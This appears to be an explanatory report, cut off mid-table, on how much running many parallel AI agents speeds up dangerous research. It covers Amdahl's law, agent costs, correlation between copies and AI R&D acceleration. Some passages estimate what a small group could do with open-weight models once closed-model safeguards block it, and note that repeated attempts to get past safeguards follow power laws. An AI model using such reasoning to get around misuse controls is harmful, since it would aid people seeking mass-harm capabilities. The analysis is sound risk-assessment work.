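# How much do many parallel AI instances accelerate dangerous research?

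## What does it mean to run many AI copies, and what counts as acceleration?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write, reason and operate other software from a very large body of text and from practice on tasks. Training one takes a company months and a great deal of hardware. Running it takes far less, so the company can run many copies at once, either to serve many customers or to put thousands of copies to work on a single problem. Many copies could also work on research that does mass harm, such as the development of cyberattacks, dangerous biology or weapons design. How much sooner such research would succeed as a result is a fairly new question. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) examines the related question of how well AI research divides among parallel workers. Trammell,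 an economist at the research group Epoch AI, calls that question important and "barely" studied.

An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model. Each instance has its own context, the text it can take into account at a given moment, and cannot access other instances' work unless software passes it along. An instance becomes an agent when it has tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and works through a task over many steps, using the result of each step in the next. Several agents working on one problem are an agent team, whether or not they exchange messages. The press often calls such a team a "swarm".

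An AI model is easy to copy because everything it has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that can be duplicated like any other file. A new virologist needs school, university and years of supervised work, and the next one takes just as long. Trammell points out that new AI instances need no such education, since they can start with identical weights and context and can share code and experiment logs. Each copy still costs money for chips and electricity while it runs. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on the likely number of human-level systems, argues that the effect of copying depends on this running cost. If it is high, only a handful of copies will exist and the world will hardly change, but if it is low, there may be hundreds of millions.

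### Four quantities

People who talk about "a million AI researchers" often conflate four factors that can vary independently: the number of copies, their serial speed (how fast one instance thinks and acts), their ability, and the budget for experiments (the computation, laboratory time and materials used to test ideas).

Adding copies directly changes only how many instances are running. Each instance generates text no faster than it would alone and is no better at the work. Extra copies don't add laboratory space either. In AI research, they may even leave less computing power for experiments, since copies and experiments run on the same kind of chip.

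Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced every employee of an AI company, each with the employee's skills but thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply mental labour by 900, while computation for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, with enough left over to run the copies. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most said it wouldn't speed up more because experiments take time to run and the computation for them is limited. The sample is small and drawn from the interviewers' own networks, and the interviewees stressed how unsure they were. Because the scenario increases both the number of copies and their speed, it doesn't show how much 30 copies at ordinary speed would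 accelerate progress. The effect would presumably be smaller, since faster thinking also shortens steps that must be done in sequence.

Buyers can already choose between a faster copy and more copies. Anthropic sells its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, with an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price for the same amount of text, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. An hour of one fast copy can therefore cost as much as an hour of five ordinary copies, which together produce twice as much text. The five copies are better value for work that splits into independent pieces, but four of them would add little to a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

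### Three meanings of acceleration

Acceleration can mean that parallel copies get the same result sooner, get more results in the same time, or get a result that no single copy would have reached. An invented example shows how much the acceleration from the same ten agents can depend on which definition is used.

Suppose a problem takes one agent 100 hours, with 40 hours spent on steps that must be done in order and 60 on checks that can be done in any order. Ten agents can split the checks and finish them in 6 hours, but the other steps still take 40, so the answer arrives after 46 hours. The speed-up, which is the time without the extra copies divided by the time with them, is 100/46, or about 2.2. Amdahl's law generalizes this: the part of a job that can't be divided limits the gain from extra workers. If the ten agents instead work on ten such problems, one each, they produce ten answers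 in 100 hours rather than one. Output rises tenfold, but no answer arrives sooner than it would with a single agent working on that problem.

For the remaining meaning, suppose a much harder problem, where a 100-hour attempt has a 1% chance of success. A single agent will almost certainly fail. If ten agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, just under 10%. With 300 agents, it is about 95%.

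| What the ten agents do | Outcome for one agent | Outcome for ten |
|---|---|---|
| Share one problem | Answer after 100 hours | Answer after 46 hours |
| Take ten problems, one each | 1 answer in 100 hours | 10 answers in 100 hours |
| All attempt one very hard problem | 1% chance of success | About 10% chance of success |

The last row generously assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when every agent has the same weights, and that someone can tell the one good answer from the 299 bad ones. The tenfold gain in the middle row also requires ten different problems. Trammell observes that a factory with twice the machines and staff can always make twice as much of the same product, whereas a second copy of the same research paper is worth almost nothing. Economic models of growth usually represent all these effects with a single number, the parallelization exponent, which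 determines how much faster progress goes when the number of researchers rises.

The phrase "no single copy would have reached" is also imprecise, because one agent could make the 300 attempts one after another in 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years. Much of what looks like a new ability in a large team is therefore work that one agent could also do, but too slowly for anyone to wait for it. A stronger claim is that agents who build on each other's partial findings can do things that one agent could not do through any amount of repetition. People disagree about this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running many agents in parallel will dramatically increase capability.

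Which meaning of acceleration matters depends on who is doing the research. A state with a working weapons programme would mostly save time. A criminal group that attacks many targets benefits from producing more. For a few people with no expert, the question is whether they can get a result at all.

### How many copies, and at what price

There is no public count of the AI agents now running, but there are good estimates of how fast the capacity to run them is growing. Li combined chip sales with a measure of how well each chip serves agents, and estimated that the capacity for inference (running models, as opposed to training them) grew 4.6 times in one year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI, November 2026). Raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times over the same year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At those rates, the capacity to run agents doubles in between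 five and six months, and raw computing capacity doubles in almost nine.

Much of the difference comes from newer chips, which suit this kind of work far better than their arithmetic speed suggests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find how many a system can run at once per megawatt of power. It sets a minimum speed for each agent, because a system can run more agents if each one is slower. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's results on measures of this kind. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, Nvidia's current GB300 system ran about 61,400 agents per megawatt, compared with about 2,600 for the older H200.

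Projections run much higher. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI chips manufacturers could build with the specialised memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the resulting range as 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents with the most capable models. Since agents don't sleep, Li and Bye equate that with the weekly hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with an efficient open-weight model, at least eleven times as many, but those agents would be weaker. All these figures are upper limits based on hardware, some of which may come into service late. They also don't measure how much useful work the agents could do. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla,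 2025) put OpenAI's capacity in the tens of millions, "but only on a narrow set of tasks". Paying customers also compete for the same chips, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found demand growing much faster than supply.

Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports an output speed of 98 tokens a second. An agent writing continuously at that speed would produce about 353,000 tokens an hour, for roughly $14.

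Real agents can cost more or less than that figure. They save money by not writing while a program runs or a page loads, but they also reread their earlier work at every step. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker, lists stored text of this kind at $0.20 per million tokens. An agent that took 200 steps an hour with 100,000 tokens of past work in view would therefore add $4 an hour, plus the full price of anything it read for the first time. The resulting rough figure of $14 an hour will soon be out of date, because the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

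At that rate, three very different purses buy the following. The laboratory's budget is real. The other two are round figures for comparison.

| Who pays | Budget | Agents at $14 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier lab | $10 billion, one quarter | About 325,000, day and night for three months |
| A state programme | $1 billion, one year | About 8,100, day and night for a year |
| A small group | $100,000 | 100 for three days, or one for nearly ten months |

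Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It could not spend all of that on one project, since the money also covers training new models and serving customers. However, a lab runs its own model at cost, while the list price presumably includes a margin.

A state's position depends more on the hardware within its borders than on its budget for tokens. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Most other governments have to share the rest. But by Nvidia's figures, a modest ten-megawatt facility would run about 600,000 agents using an open-weight model.

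For a small group, access may be a bigger obstacle than money. Fable 5.2 has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers the version without them, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to authorized organizations (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). A group that cannot get past those controls can download an open-weight model instead. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these match the cyber capabilities that leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. In one of its controlled tests, an open-weight model completed a serious attack task for about $1,000 per target, Bogaart and colleagues report. At that price, $100,000 would pay for about a hundred runs. The half-year delay offers real protection, but only against what the newest models can do.

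### The stages of a dangerous project

Dangerous research is research whose results would let someone cause mass harm. It includes defensive work that an attacker could repurpose, so whether an experiment counts as dangerous may depend on who runs it. Such a project has five stages: idea, design, testing, production in the needed quantity, and use. The stages overlap, and the project returns to design after a failed test, often more than once.

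Copies help most with proposing and sifting ideas, which a thousand instances can do at the same time. The main waste is that many will propose the same ideas. Design is also mental work, but the parts of a design have to fit together, so one agent's choice constrains another's and somebody has to reconcile them.

Testing speed differs sharply between fields. AI agents can test software themselves, on a thousand computers at once, in minutes. Biological and chemical tests need a wet lab, where people or robots handle physical materials, and the physical processes take time however many agents are working. One researcher Forethought interviewed expected real-world data to arrive extremely slowly relative to the amount of mental labour available, and suggested using that labour to find better ways to get physical feedback.

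Software needs almost no production, because making another unit only means copying a file. For a physical weapon, production may be the longest and most expensive stage, since it requires factories, scarce materials and skilled staff. AI copies can plan that work and look for faults in it, but they don't carry it out. Use depends on access to a target and a human decision to go ahead, and by then the defenders may be running AI copies too.

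## How much of a research project has to be done in sequence?

Amdahl's law has a simple formula. Suppose one worker would finish the job in one unit of time. A share p of the work divides perfectly among any number of workers, and the rest, 1 − p, consists of steps that each wait for the one before. N workers finish the divisible share in p/N, but the sequential share still takes 1 − p. The new total is the sum of the two, so the speed-up S is:

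S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If a project would take one agent 100 days and 90% of the work can be divided, ten agents would finish it in 19 days. The divisible work would take them 9 days instead of 90, but the sequential work would still take 10.

| Agents | Days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 10 |

Going from 100 agents to 1,000 brings the result forward by about 19 hours. The maximum speedup is 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the work that can be divided, so it depends only on how much must be done in sequence. A project that is 95% divisible can go at most 20 times faster, and one that is half divisible at most twice as fast. The same arithmetic applies when AI speeds up part of the work without dividing it. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), an essay on scientific progress, gives the example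 of an AI that does 40% of the work 90 times faster. The whole job then goes only about 65% faster.

Faster agents can raise this ceiling, which stays the same however many agents are added. If the sequential steps run k times as fast, they take (1 − p)/k of the original time, and the ceiling rises to k/(1 − p). Suppose the team in the example uses a model's fast mode, at 2.5 times the usual speed, for the sequential steps alone, so that they take 4 days instead of 10. Ten agents then finish the project in 13 days, a hundred finish in just under 5, and the ceiling rises from 10 to 25. This calculation assumes that the agents spend all 10 sequential days thinking and writing. If 4 of those days were spent waiting for a machine to finish a test, fast mode would reduce the sequential part only to 6.4 days, and the ceiling would be about 16.

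*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, makes the stronger claim that insight is fundamentally sequential. On this view, an AI that thinks 100 times faster could do a year of that thinking in a few days, but more instances would not help at all. This conclusion comes from a model rather than a measurement, and it is probably too strong. Instances that try different approaches at the same time can reach a successful idea sooner, though they can't build on it until one of them has it.

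The formula also assumes a job of fixed size, as *Re-evaluating scaling methods for distributed parallel systems* (2020) points out, but researchers with more help often take on a bigger job instead. If ten agents spent the full 100 days on an enlarged project, with 10 days of sequential work and 90 days of divisible work each, they would do 9.1 times as much work as one agent. This version of the calculation is named after the computer scientist John Gustafson. It measures output, though, and the project still takes 100 days. A more serious problem is that p is hard to estimate, even when the job is running a computer program. In research, people discover which tasks depend on others as they go along.

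### The critical path

Amdahl's formula divides a project into a part that is perfectly divisible and a part that is not divisible at all. In most projects, the steps depend on each other in more complicated ways, which planners show in a chart with an arrow from each step to the steps that depend on it.

Suppose a team is building a piece of software. They first write the specification, which takes 2 days. They can then design a prototype (8 days), collect test data (6 days) and write the manual (5 days) at the same time. The first test (4 days) needs both the prototype and the data. After that test, the team revises the prototype (3 days) and then runs a second test (4 days). No other task depends on the manual.

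The steps add up to 32 days of work. The longest chain of steps that must be done in order, called the critical path, takes 21 days: the specification, the prototype, the first test, the revision and the second test. If one agent handles each step, no team can finish in less than 21 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 32/21, or about 1.5. Two agents are enough to reach this limit, because one can follow the critical path while the other collects the data and writes the manual.

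The chart also shows which tasks are worth speeding up. Collecting the data in 1 day rather than 6 does not shorten the project. Designing the prototype in 6 days rather than 8 shortens it by 2 days, but designing it any faster saves no more time, because the first test would still have to wait for the data. Speeding up the slowest chain of tasks therefore helps only until another chain becomes the slowest.

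In the example, revision happens once. A hard research project may need many rounds of revision, and nobody can sensibly design the fifth round before reading the results of the fourth. Extra agents can prepare more candidates for each round, which may reduce the number of rounds, but each remaining round still takes just as long.

### Testing the law on teams of AI agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) tested whether AI teams obey Amdahl's law. Teams of one to five agents worked on three coding jobs: writing a library of mathematical functions, analysing simulated data and drawing an image in code. Each job had 20 subtasks. In the highly parallel version 18 were independent, in the mixed version 10 were independent and 10 formed a chain, and in the highly serial version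 16 were interdependent. The researchers treated the parallel fraction, p, as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

For five agents, Amdahl's law predicts speed-ups of at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, so the agents had little to negotiate. Teams gained more on more parallel jobs, as predicted. But on the highly parallel jobs the speed-up was about 2.2, significantly below the predicted limits, which range from 1.8 for two agents to 3.6 for five. The shortfall came mainly from the GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams; the Claude teams alone were not significantly below the limits. On the highly serial jobs, teams were on average 1.13 times as fast as a single agent and used 5.8 times as many tokens.

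In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks. The median speed-up across all jobs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for teams with fixed assignments. The one advantage of free choice was that agents could take over a slow agent's work, which cut the average time an agent spent waiting for the slowest from 2.6 seconds a round to 1.4.

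These were small teams on short jobs, and stronger models have since appeared. Better models may well waste less effort on collisions, as the Claude result suggests, but they still couldn't exceed the bound, because it comes from the structure of the job. A larger limitation is that Mieczkowski and colleagues set the dependencies themselves. Their results support using Amdahl's law as an upper limit for AI teams, but don't show what value of p to use for real research.

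### Is there a ceiling on useful research effort?

Economists have mostly modelled research without a ceiling of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard model, in which the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, called the parallelization exponent. An exponent below 1 allows for wasted effort. If it were 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many would make it a thousand times as fast. With enough researchers, any rate of progress would be possible.

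Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a project to lower production costs at a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers joined the project, they could not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to think of improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

Trammell therefore adds another input to the model, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide work, do it simultaneously, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples would include software for managing teams of agents and an accurate simulator of the production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once. The research effort that contributes is then either the effort available or the effort that current parallelization technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. Trammell thinks that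 in the past the limit was usually the supply of researchers. Automation could reverse that by increasing the supply of researchers much faster than parallelization technology improves.

The argument is mainly about AI research, where better AI provides more and better researchers, who then improve AI again. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The usual forecast then holds, and if that forecast was for explosive progress, explosive progress follows.
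- It improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the field's technology as a whole. The explosion still comes, but more slowly.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A weapons project has no such feedback loop, since the weapon doesn't improve the agents that designed it. The ceiling still applies, and adding agents beyond it would waste money. Even in AI research, the loop may be too weak. Cunningham, Trammell and colleagues calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

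There are signs that parallelization technology can improve quickly. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 very hard mathematics problems to GPT-6.1 Sol under different forms of organisation. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that first explored alternatives and then had a team check promising answers solved 78%. Organisation alone greatly increased the share of problems solved, but this doesn't show how many more agents the better system could use productively.

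Other evidence points the opposite way. Naam reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Tokens are a poor measure of the number of agents, and many were presumably used for things other than experiments. Still, the gap is so wide that something must have limited how many experiments the extra mental work produced, whether a shortage of chips or difficulty in dividing the work.

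Nobody has yet measured the ceiling directly. Trammell suggests having larger and larger populations of agents try to make the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient, and measuring how much progress each population makes in a fixed period. The period is fixed because progress on a long project also slows as the easy improvements run out, and researchers could mistake that slowdown for an effect of adding agents. The experiment would show at what point further agents mostly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, and how much better coordination tools would shift that point. NanoGPT is a favourable case, with a clear score and short test runs, so the ceiling for laboratory research would probably be lower.

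### Was *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law?

Some forecasters expect AI to speed up research so much that it would leave almost no time for slow steps. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group that included Eli Lifland, estimates how much AI will multiply the pace of AI research as it improves. The multiplier is 5 once AI can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer, 25 once it can do the job of the best human researcher, 250 once it is vastly better than that researcher, and 2,000 once it is much better than the best humans at every mental task. The group estimated that people would need 95 years to make the last of these advances without AI's help. At 250 times that pace, it would take less than five months.

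Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that such factors require nearly every detail of the work to speed up. A 250-fold speedup allows at most 0.4% of the original work to stay at human speed, and a 2,000-fold speedup allows at most 0.05%, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year. In a later exchange, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities, in which AI is far better than people at 150, moderately better at 40 and hardly better at 10. If those 10 make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times faster.

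The forecasters had already answered part of this. Suppose that experiments take up 50 days of a 100-day project and AI doesn't speed them up. Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 2 if the project still needs the same experiments. But an AI with excellent judgement would choose better experiments, so the team would need fewer of them. If a quarter as many gave the same result, they would take 12.5 days and the cap would rise to 8. Newman accepted that this could happen but doubted that it would work for every bottleneck. AI research also includes cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and choosing experiments well doesn't make up for slowness in all of those. Newman also expected such judgement to be among the last skills AI acquired.

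Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied more effectively that the milestones in *AI 2027* are defined by the tasks AI does worst. An AI counts as a superhuman researcher only if it beats people at every task in AI research, including the ones that would otherwise hold everything up. By that definition, none of the 10 laggards remain. Newman agreed in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025) and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but pointed out that such demanding milestones may take longer to reach. As long as AI is superb at some tasks and mediocre at others, the original objection still applies.

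Newman also had some doubts about the period after the milestones, because the supply of chips, real-world data and human experts would hardly grow over such short periods, and even minor delays would prevent a multiplier of 2,000. One person who replied to Newman's first essay used pure mathematics as an example of research that needs no experiments. They predicted that a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster than people, would make progress more than 1,000 times as fast. That may be right, but speed alone would account for a factor of 1,000, so the example is little evidence of how much the billion copies would add.

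### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland make a broader argument for large accelerations. They compare three imaginary AI companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | As at leading AI companies now | Among the world's 100 best |
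| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Each company has the same total computation, about 10 million chips running for a year. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar change, so it should also bring a speed-up of at least 10 times, and their best guess is 20. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to be only slightly faster, has to explain why better labour would stop helping much beyond today's level.

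They discount heavily for the difficulty of using more people. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, but they treat this as about as useful as NormalCorp's fivefold staff advantage over SlowCorp, a factor of about 3. They also assume that the problem of copies thinking too much alike has been solved. Most of the predicted acceleration therefore comes from speed and ability, and the argument supports a much smaller contribution from extra copies than the figure of 20 suggests.

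Slowing down and speeding up may also not be symmetric. Under Amdahl's law, a company could lose a lot from slower staff but gain little from faster ones. Suppose research time today is half thinking and half waiting for experiments, one after the other. Thinking 50 times slower would make the work take 25.5 times as long, while thinking 50 times faster would reduce it to 51% of the present time, a speedup of less than two times.

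Greenblatt and Lifland consider an objection of this type, using wheat as an example. A farm with a hundredth of its water produces far less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much produces hardly any more. They respond by imagining aliens who are 50 times slower than people. The aliens could make the same objection about speeding up to our level, and they would be wrong. Unless we have good reason to think our position is different, we should expect a similar gain.

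We may be able to tell which position we are in by measuring how much time researchers spend thinking and how much they spend waiting. In the half-and-half example, people spend 50% on each, while the aliens would spend 98% thinking and 2% waiting. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this analysis can be reliable without experiments that vary the labour. They also note that AI researchers' supply of computation has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without chips or people becoming useless. That growth is evidence against a sharp limit close to present conditions, but weaker evidence about a sudden 50-fold jump, because companies had years to adapt their methods to each increase in chips.

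Waiting time would be a more serious problem for AutomatedCorp than the table suggests. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore the very long training runs that 50 years would allow, because the real period is one year. If a training run takes a calendar month, researchers thinking 50 times faster wait the equivalent of more than four years for the result, and they can use one run's results to design the next only about a dozen times that year. Trammell similarly points out that more chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each experiment.

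### Working around the slow steps

While they wait for slow experiments, the fast researchers could run smaller ones that finish in hours, write simulators that replace some tests, or study old results more closely. A group that is content with an unreliable product can also skip tests that a company or an army would insist on, which shortens the critical path even without AI. These options are the best reason not to treat today's sequential share as permanent. They help some projects more than others, since a simulator is only useful for a process that people already understand well, and somebody has to check it against reality first.

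Large numbers of copies can save sequential time by preparing for several outcomes at once. If a test has ten possible results, ten teams can each plan the next step for one of them, so that the right plan is ready when the result comes in. Planning two tests ahead takes 100 teams, and planning five ahead takes 100,000. Every tenfold increase in copies therefore lets the project plan only one more test ahead. Running the later tests early multiplies the number of tests in the same way. Trammell describes the extreme case, in which a company tries every possible AI model at once and keeps the best. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, far too many to store. Good judgement can replace a very large number of copies. A researcher who can rule out eight of the ten results before each test needs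 only 32 teams to plan five tests ahead.

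## Do copies of the same model find different things?

Running many copies separately on the same hard problem helps only if their attempts differ. Two instances with the same weights and instructions rarely write the same text, because the software picks each token at random according to probabilities the model assigns. An early difference can change the approach an instance takes for the rest of its attempt, or only the wording.

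### Trying many times

The earlier calculation for ten agents with a 1% chance each works for any number of independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. At the earlier rough estimate of $14 an hour, 1,000 one-hour attempts would cost $14,000, and they could all run in the same hour.

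The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct. To identify a correct answer, the team needs a verifier, which is a quick and reliable test of whether an answer is right. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small open-weight model answer 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.4% after 10,000. But when they had to choose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

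Results were much better where software could check the work. One model fixed 15.9% of a set of faults in real computer programs with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

Even a good test can leave a lot of work if correct answers are rare. Suppose one answer in a thousand is right, and the test accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. It will accept about 10 right answers and 100 wrong ones from 10,000 attempts. Somebody then has to check all 110 by a slower method, which is easy if that means running a program but hard if it means doing laboratory experiments.

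### Why real gains are slower

The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard, and its predictions are badly wrong when that isn't true. Brown and colleagues found that Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems on the first attempt. If the model had that chance on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. They actually solved 7.1%, because the model had a reasonable chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest.

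Suppose a quarter of the problems in a mixture have a one in 10 chance of being solved on each attempt, a quarter have one in 100, a quarter one in 1,000 and the last quarter one in 10,000. The average chance per attempt is 2.8%.

| Attempts per problem | Solved if all problems had the average chance | Solved with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 25% | 19% |
| 100 | 94% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 68% |
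| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 91% |

With the mixture, each tenfold increase in attempts adds at most about 25 percentage points to the average success rate, because it brings one more group of problems within reach. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes how the average success rate follows a power law in the number of attempts, approaching 100% much more slowly than the formula gives for a single problem. Researchers found the same pattern when they repeatedly tried to get past models' safeguards.

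The mixture also matters for a team with only one problem, since the team doesn't know how hard its problem is. If the problem is equally likely to belong to any of the four groups, the right-hand column gives the chance of success. A thousand failures would suggest that the problem is one of the hardest, so the next thousand attempts would be less likely to succeed than the first thousand were. Some problems may be out of reach. Pythia, a family of older models, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

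### Searching for the best idea

Many research tasks have no single right answer, and the team wants the best of many candidates. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 independent ideas is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above.

If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, going from 10,000 ideas to a million costs a hundred times as much and improves the best one by a single standard deviation. A model whose average idea was one standard deviation better would achieve the same improvement with only 10,000 ideas. Many copies of a weak model are therefore a poor substitute for a better model in this kind of search. Generating more ideas helps more if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. For example, if each standard deviation made an idea ten times as valuable,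 the best of a million would be worth roughly 200 times as much as the best of a hundred.

These figures also assume a perfect judge. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked the authors of recent preprints to rate AI-generated hypotheses about the puzzles in their own papers. They then compared those ratings with the ratings of AI judges, and no judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists'. If we treat the scientists' ratings as the true quality, choosing with such a judge gives only 35% of the expected gain:

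| Ideas | Best idea, perfect judge | Chosen idea, judge with correlation 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

A perfect judge would do as well with 14 ideas as this judge does with a million. Scientists' ratings can also be wrong, and judges can improve. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences beat leading AI judges by up to 27%. Even so, for a project without a good test, spending money on judging ideas would probably help more than spending it on producing more.

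### Effective team size

So far each copy has counted as a separate source of answers. If copies tend to make the same mistakes, agreement among a thousand of them may be little better evidence than one copy's answer.

Statisticians have long had a correction for this, which they developed for surveys that question many people from the same household or town. Suppose each of N copies is right with probability p, and any two copies' results have correlation ρ. If the copies were independent, the variance of the share that are right would be p(1 − p)/N. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The effective team size is the number of independent copies whose average would be equally reliable:

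N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between copies, 10,000 copies are worth about 10 independent ones. A hundred copies are worth 9.2, and a million are still worth about 10, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann's finding that when people pulled on a rope together, output per person fell as the group grew. The agents answered hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Hard and GPQA, and numerical word problems from GSM-Hard. Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, agents saw each other's answers before revising. In one control they saw only their own earlier answer, and in another they saw answers to unrelated questions.

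The researchers allowed the correlation to change with team size, as ρ = cN^(−β). The share of the team that counts as independent is then:

R(N) = N_eff / N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The number c sets how strong the correlation is, and β sets how fast the correlation falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the correlation stays constant and the effective size can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing but ever more slowly, in proportion to N^β. If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the team's size.

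The effective size of debating teams had a hard ceiling on all three sets of questions. For copies of the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, the ceiling was about 1.2 on both multiple-choice sets and 1.8 on the word problems, so thirty debating agents gave hardly more variety of answers than one. Debate caused the ceiling on the word problems. Without debate, the effective size of a 30-agent team reached about 6 and was still growing, with β around 0.25. At that rate, doubling the effective size takes 16 times as many agents. On MMLU-Hard, however, the copies agreed almost completely before they had seen each other's answers.

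Revising their answers raised the agents' accuracy on the word problems from 10% to between 26% and 28%. Agents that saw only their own earlier answers gained about as much as those that debated, so the gain came from revising rather than from debate. Other forms of teamwork may do better than a debate over short answers.

Mixing models raised the ceiling:

| Questions | Ceiling, copies of Qwen2.5-7B | Ceiling, three model families |
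|---|---|---|
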